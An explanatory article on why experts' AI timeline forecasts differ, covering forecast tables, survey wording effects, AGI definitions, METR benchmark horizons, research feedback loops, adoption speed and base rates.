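# Expert disagreement about AI timelines: when it is healthy debate and when it signals a problem

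## What AI timelines are and how far apart expert forecasts stand

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Most public forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though forecasters define it differently and some prefer a narrower milestone, such as AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. People have made such forecasts since the early decades of the field, which dates from 1956. The forecasts now matter for practical planning because a regulator or a new branch of safety research takes years to build, and the arrival date determines whether there is enough time.

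The people who study AI timelines most closely disagree by decades. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive during 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a standing panel at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, expected AGI in 2050.

Some observers consider this gap normal for a hard scientific question, since the event has never happened, the evidence is indirect and able people weigh it differently. Others consider it a failure. They argue that if specialists cannot agree to within twenty years, their dates are uninformative, or at least no government will act on them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expected most readers to have something like the second reaction. *AI Timelines* (2021)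 describes a sceptic who finds the discussion small and insular, and wants to wait until a mature field of experts has reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agrees that the discussion is insular but rejects waiting for such a consensus.

Choosing between these readings requires some idea of how large the disagreement is, and a list of years is a poor guide to that.

### What a timeline contains

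A full timeline is a probability distribution that assigns a chance of arrival to each year and the remainder to "never". Two common summaries in this literature are the median and the 80% interval. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which that chance reaches 90%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside it.

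In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms, which gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after that. The remaining 24% fell in later terms, even though Kokotajlo is known for short timelines.

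Individual uncertainty is the doubt within one person's forecast, and the spread is the distance between different people's forecasts. Even one person's forecast can span many years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, a range of 18 years.

Comparing medians makes it easy to confuse disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. Ord compared the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and covered many of the same years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities across all the questions put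 to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. That result covers many kinds of question, so it may not hold exactly for the date of AGI. Still, it suggests that about half of the variation would have remained if the panelists had settled all their differences.

### Who counts as an expert

No job or credential makes someone an expert on this question. Karnofsky lists AI, neuroscience, growth economics, probability and the history of earlier hype among the fields it draws on, and nobody has a professional command of all of them. The word "expert" therefore covers several groups. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares their strengths.

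Machine-learning researchers understand the technology, and surveys can reach thousands of them, including academics with no stake in a particular company. But building AI systems is different from predicting their progress, and few researchers have any practice in forecasting. Those who answered a 2022 survey expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they had moved that forecast up to 2025, though AI could arguably do it already. Karnofsky compares relying on researchers alone to asking solar-energy developers, or oil companies, to forecast the climate.

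Leaders and staff of AI companies see models before anyone else. They also raise money on the promise of fast progress, and people who expect little from AI seldom work at these companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The company leaders' recent record makes such statements hard to dismiss as salesmanship. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and judged the company leaders only slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. However, eighteen months of benchmark scores and revenue is a short test, and it is weaker evidence about forecasts of a milestone as far-reaching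 as AGI.

Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic events a few months or years away. They know how to handle probabilities and base rates but tend to know less about AI. According to Todd, they and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. But superforecasters no longer reliably predict slower progress than AI experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, and the median AI expert answered 2030.

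Dedicated AI forecasters, such as those at the AI Futures Project, work full time on this subject and publish explicit models that others can inspect. There are few of them, and most entered the work because they already thought AI would matter a great deal. Contributors to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, share some of this bias, according to 80,000 Hours.

Economists know how slowly useful technologies spread. Alexander points out that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. But economists who forecast AI's effect on employment or growth still have to rely on someone else's estimate of when AI will have the necessary capability.

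### The forecasts as of November 2026

The table below gives recent forecasts from these groups, ordered by their 50% dates. The expert and superforecaster rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The researcher row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey that Katja Grace led for the research group AI Impacts. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

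| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Condition | 50% date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 | 35–65% chance, before 2028, of AI that can automate all white-collar work |
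| Metaculus, via 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | None | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord, Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | None | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
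| Ege Erdil, via Forethought | Reported in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | None given | 2045 | None given |
| AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans in every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2047 | None given |
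| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | As for superforecasters | As for superforecasters | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

The forecasts in the rows are for different milestones, which explains some of the distance between them. An AI that can run a research laboratory may exist well before one that beats strong professionals in every office occupation.

Both forecasts also depend on conditions. The 2050 date from the institute's panel applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those two years. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it puts the panel several years further from the AI Futures Project than the table suggests. The project's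 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues are calling for one, which would also push their date back.

The forecasts were also collected at different times. The institute closed its survey on 11 May 2026. Six months later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast, mainly because METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. We do not know what the panelists would answer today. The lag is longer in the surveys of researchers. AI Impacts published another in September 2026, but its more than 1,000 respondents had answered in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems with a million-dollar reward for each, was about 2054. By the month of publication, OpenAI had announced a solution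 to one. Mathematicians have yet to validate it formally, which may take years, but a survey published in 2026 can clearly reflect older expectations.

The earliest row rests on several methods that give somewhat different dates. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line and got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. When they extrapolated the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work, they got mid-2028. They also read METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and when they kept only the runs of their main model that matched this reading, the median was February 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given such an acceleration a less than 4% chance. The group acknowledged this failure and said they had no firm explanation for it, which is a reason to treat the new date as uncertain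 too.

Others took METR's findings seriously but did not go as far as predicting 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the updates were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. According to a September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some tentative extrapolations have AI reaching a more modest milestone, completing months-long AI research projects, by mid-2028.

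### How the forecasts have moved since 2020

Almost every group expects advanced AI sooner than it did a few years ago. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 50 years away. In 2021 Karnofsky was trying to persuade readers to take the subject more seriously, yet he gave roughly a 50% chance that AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future would arrive by 2060. That is later than any 50% date in the table. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

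Comparisons like these can mislead if different people answer each time. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On its scale, 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals barely changed their answers, and 11% of all participants lowered theirs by more than a point. Forecasts within this fixed panel did shift towards larger and earlier effects, but more slowly than headlines about AI would suggest.

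Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, has described how this drift changed what people mean by "short" and "long" timelines. As Ord summarises her essay, "short" used to mean 10 to 20 years, and "long" meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, if it came this century at all. Now "short" means within about five years, and many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Both camps now expect it much sooner, but the longer forecast is still at least twice the shorter one. The panel's median of 2050 shows that some informed people remain outside the new range.

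Forecasts have moved in both directions. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution shifted later while Erdil's shifted earlier, which brought two of the best-known opponents closer together. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moved two years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo explained that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported his new estimate as "around 2030".

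By April 2026 the direction had changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved up their medians for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the same three forecasters called their timelines only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November they had returned to 2027, the year in the title of the scenario they had moved away from the previous winter.

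## How definitions, question wording and single dates create apparent disagreement

Forecasters who hold the same view of the future could still publish dates that are years apart, because they choose different milestones, answer differently worded questions and pick different single years to summarize wide probability distributions. The effect of wording is the easiest to measure, because AI Impacts has asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers different versions of the same question.

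### Different milestones under one name

Three surveys of researchers have asked when "HLMI" (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) will arrive, but each defined it differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

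The last few per cent of tasks can add many years to a forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected most of the 39 tasks on its list to be feasible within ten years, but they expected AI to need 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. A single forecaster could therefore expect AI to match typical workers in most professions by 2032 but to beat them at every task only in 2045.

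Definitions of AGI differ even more. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued current frontier AI already counts as AGI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050. Both claims could be true, because the panel's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Two wordings of the same question

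In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One group of 1,714 estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group of 774 estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

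*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the tasks group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the occupations group by 2116. The answers should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. To get these dates, Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

A similar gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the occupations date was 122 years away in 2016. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported its dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

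| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap remained in the new round, even though the predicted dates moved earlier again, and the authors still do not know why it is so large. The sample is also slightly weaker than the previous one. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

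Taken literally, the two dates imply that AI will do everything better than people, including AI research, and that the world will then leave that ability largely unused for generations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expected this. Probably few individuals do, since different people answered the two questions. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views beforehand.

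Grace and her co-authors suggest several explanations for the gap. Only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so the occupations group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The occupations forecast doesn't reach 20% until 2051, when the tasks forecast is already above 50%. Assuming the two questions describe the same event, researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption of science at roughly 60% or more for the condition alone to produce that difference.

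People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". However, when asked to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the occupations group most often chose one in computing and mathematics. That question and the ones before it may have contributed to the gap by making these respondents more cautious. Before they gave a date for all occupations, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time and then think of an especially difficult case.

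AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone's probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. For the tasks question, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the group that estimated years and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities.

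*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the effect of question wording in the raw answers. When researchers were asked for the year by which the chance of arrival was 50%, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the chance of arrival within 20 years, the median answer was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

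AI Impacts designed the survey questions carefully. Grace explains in its *FAQ* that her team tested them on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that it keeps the different versions because earlier rounds showed how much the differences matter. But most readers see only one version. Adamczewski found that other writers quote the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. Grace (2022) admitted that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the occupations question. When Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median forecast instead of the average, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073. He advises against quoting any single year from the survey.

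Wording can also change after the experts have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the figure in his technology blog as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. These claims differ, because a panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. The institute's own report had also presented the figure as a plain probability. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original wording after criticism.

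### Conditions that drop out of the headline

When people repeat a forecast's date, they can easily leave out the condition attached to it, such as the AI Futures Project's assumption of no substantial slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if there is no slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is one. If the forecaster also thinks a slowdown has a one-in-three chance, the overall probability is two-thirds of 50% plus one-third of 10%, or about 37%. Two people could therefore have the same expectations even though one quotes 50% and the other quotes 37%.

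Conditional forecasts can also hide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 median assumes that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Under that condition, an enthusiast who is 95% sure that AGI will come this century and a sceptic who gives it a 30% chance could both name 2050 as the median date. Yet the enthusiast would be giving a 47.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and the sceptic only 15%.

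### Several dates from one distribution

A forecaster with a full probability distribution still has to choose which number to quote. Suppose the time until some milestone follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Like most published AI timelines, this distribution rises to an early peak and has a long tail of later dates. Its median is 8 years and its sigma, which sets the width, is 1. The table gives the common ways of summarising it, where e is about 2.718.

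| Summary | Calculation | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8 × e^(−1.28) | 2.2 | 10% |
| Mode (most likely time) | 8 × e^(−1) | 2.9 | 16% |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Mean (average) | 8 × e^(0.5) | 13.2 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 8 × e^(1.28) | 28.8 | 90% |

Two people who hold exactly this view at the start of 2027 can seem to disagree by about a decade if one quotes the most likely time, the end of 2029, and the other quotes the average, early 2040.

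They could also argue without naming a date. In an essay for Forethought, Ord attributes much of the disagreement about timelines to people "describing different parts of the same elephant". He writes that those who stress the next few years often do so because rapid change would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative people reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Both are right in the lognormal example, which gives arrival a 16% chance within three years and a 23% chance between 10 and 20 years from now.

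Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050, was proportionally even wider than the example. His 90% date was at least 25 times as far away as his 10% date, compared with 13 times in the example. Giving only the median, which was four years away, would have conveyed little of that range. Ord thinks that almost anyone who heard "4 years" would have understood it as "between 3 and 5 years". Kokotajlo has since shortened his timeline.

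Giving a single year also gives critics a date on which to call the forecast wrong. Ord expects some people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction when its date arrives, although its authors intended the scenario as an illustration. That would overstate how wrong the forecasters were, just as quoting only their medians overstates how much they disagree.

### Testing whether a dispute is about words

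Recalculation cannot settle a dispute about whether AGI already exists. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026). Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is now debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the climb through it, but once they reach the first mist, they may disagree about whether they have entered the cloud.

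In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether such an argument is about more than the choice of word. He calls a dispute verbal if the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language that describes them. In the test, they stop using the disputed word and look for a claim in other words that they still disagree about and that is part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the world; otherwise, it is probably only verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express them, but AGI is almost certainly not one of them.

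His example is the argument over whether Pluto is a planet. Astronomers can agree on Pluto's size and orbit, so if they stop using the word "planet", they may find nothing left to disagree about.

Suppose Ana says AGI has arrived and Ben denies it. Asked to avoid the term, Ana says that current systems can do a wide range of intellectual work at the level of a trained person. Ben agrees, but objects that no company could hand a whole department over to them for a year. If Ana agrees, they differ only on whether "AGI" means breadth of ability or the ability to work alone over long periods. If Ana thinks a company could hand over a department today, they disagree about what AI can do, and a trial could settle it.

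A dispute over whether "AGI has arrived" may be verbal for one pair of experts and factual for another. Verbal disputes can still matter because, as Chalmers notes, people may have to settle a word's meaning to decide whether someone has broken a law or a contract. If a contract imposed duties once AGI existed, Ana and Ben would need an agreed definition even if they agreed about everything the systems could do.

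Researchers still disagree when a survey gives them a definition of AGI. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can perform a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to the Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll was small, and respondents could interpret "broad range" and "well-trained" differently. But they also disagreed on the more substantive question of what reaching AGI would take. About half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought that current methods were enough.

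### Disagreement on identical questions

Experts still differ widely when they answer the same question in the same form. Among the AI Impacts respondents who named a year for a 50% chance that machines could do every task, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, according to Adamczewski. The ends of that range differ by a factor of seven, while changing the form of the question roughly doubled the typical answer. For the question about occupations, the range was 20 to 200 years. Adamczewski also found that researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The researchers were partly aware of their disagreement. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would surpass people at every task, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said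 "a lot".

Forecasters also disagree on narrower questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

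The most informative case is the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question about software tasks, because the institute also asked for a short-term forecast on the same scale. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all expected that by the end of 2026, eight months away, AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert 3 to 3.5 hours. But their median dates for eight-hour tasks were up to nine years apart, at 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, even though going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings.

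## What experts really disagree about and why evidence has not settled it

Experts who expect the same benchmark results this year can still disagree by years about when the next milestone will arrive, because those results don't show how much they matter outside the test or whether progress will speed up. Most of the substantive disagreement is about four questions: whether benchmark gains carry over to real work, whether AI that speeds up AI research will start a self-sustaining loop, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how much weight to give the slow pace of past change. Researchers have brought opposing camps together several times to discuss these questions, but neither side has changed its views much.

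### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Much of the case for short timelines rests on METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models software tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

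This growth has surprised even people who follow it professionally. In January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

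The newest horizon estimates are imprecise because the best models now solve most of METR's tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The long-run growth is still not in doubt, since even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 80 times GPT-4's horizon of three years earlier.

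Critics mostly accept the growth but dispute what it means. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few require using a limited resource sparingly or have severe consequences for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. Lee adds that goals at work often change along the way and that people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

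METR's November 2026 update, which includes longer and more open-ended tasks, supports part of this criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. One likely reason for this weakness is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to see whether the choice was good.

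The most direct challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own systems. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in their internal work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates based on METR's results are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

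A 33-fold gap would not by itself justify a much later date. If horizons double every four months, AI would close it in about five doublings, or 20 months. Some of the gap is also expected, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the particular code might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is about threefold, which AI would close in about seven months.

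Naam therefore puts more weight on the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. If that continued, the real-world horizon would fall further behind the benchmarks every year, and forecasts that extrapolate the benchmarks would be badly wrong. But four months is only long enough for one doubling at METR's rate, and OpenAI changed its method between its two publications. Google has released data for just one period. Staff also choose what to delegate, so if they hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate could stay flat while the models get better. Another year of data, with some control for task difficulty, would be much more informative.

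### Whether AI can keep accelerating AI research

The shortest timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If the loop sustained itself, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability. Whether the loop would sustain itself depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

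Suppose one doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, progress accelerates. The second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the first five take about three years. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, progress slows even though AI still speeds up research. The second doubling then takes 15 months, and the first five take more than eight years.

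Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than it may seem. This applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which prompted the AI Futures Project's return to 2027. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but left open how much of it came from AI. Even if AI caused most of it, forecasters would still need to know whether the next improvement will be easier or harder to reach.

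People who doubt the loop expect bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other 20%, research would be at most five times as fast. METR's test suggests that designing useful evaluations could, for now, be part of that 20%.

Both camps accept this reasoning as long as people still do part of the research. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. In the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, they agree that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically. They disagree about full automation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues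 expect very rapid progress from that point. Narayanan and Kapoor think there would still be limits that better technical design could not remove, such as a lack of real-world data. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself in this way.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil had long defended late dates. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he was starting a company to automate all work, argued that AGI would take another three decades. For someone with that history, 20% within about two years is high. It also makes the two men look closer than their reputations suggest, although their odds still differ fourfold.

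### How fast AI spreads through the economy

AI could be capable of most office work years before most offices use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect barriers to adoption, rather than a lack of capability, to limit how quickly AI spreads, as such barriers did for earlier general-purpose technologies. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with their critics that industries will hand tasks over to AI slowly at first, as they come to trust it and build the necessary infrastructure. They disagree about what happens after "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work independently at least as well as top humans. When earlier machines took over a task, workers could move to another, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at making that move too.

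Forecasters of capability could ignore this dispute if companies first built strong AGI in the laboratory and the economy adopted it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this order is possible. They think developers will need feedback from real use to build such a system, so slow adoption would also delay the capability. In favor of the opposing view, an AI company can use its own systems for AI research, the work on which the loop depends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Naam's figures are relevant for the same reason. OpenAI and Google have strong incentives to adopt their own AI and face few of the usual obstacles, so if it fails at their longer tasks, slow adoption is probably not the explanation.

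### How much weight base rates deserve

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the case at hand. With AI, they disagree about which events are similar. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) found this difference between two groups that disagreed about the danger of AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, which has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

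The first starting point draws on far more cases, but those behind the second may resemble advanced AI more closely. There is no statistical rule for weighing the number of cases against their resemblance to advanced AI. Even a forecaster who sticks to the record has to assume either that things will stay as they are or that a trend will continue. These assumptions gave similar answers for most of history, but for a quantity that doubles every four months, they differ eightfold after a year.

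The evidence on simple rules is mixed. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On AI, by contrast, the tournament's most cautious forecasters did worst.

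### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people with opposing views of humanity's largest risks could persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters forecast and discussed these risks in four stages over four months. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had an incentive to share their best arguments.

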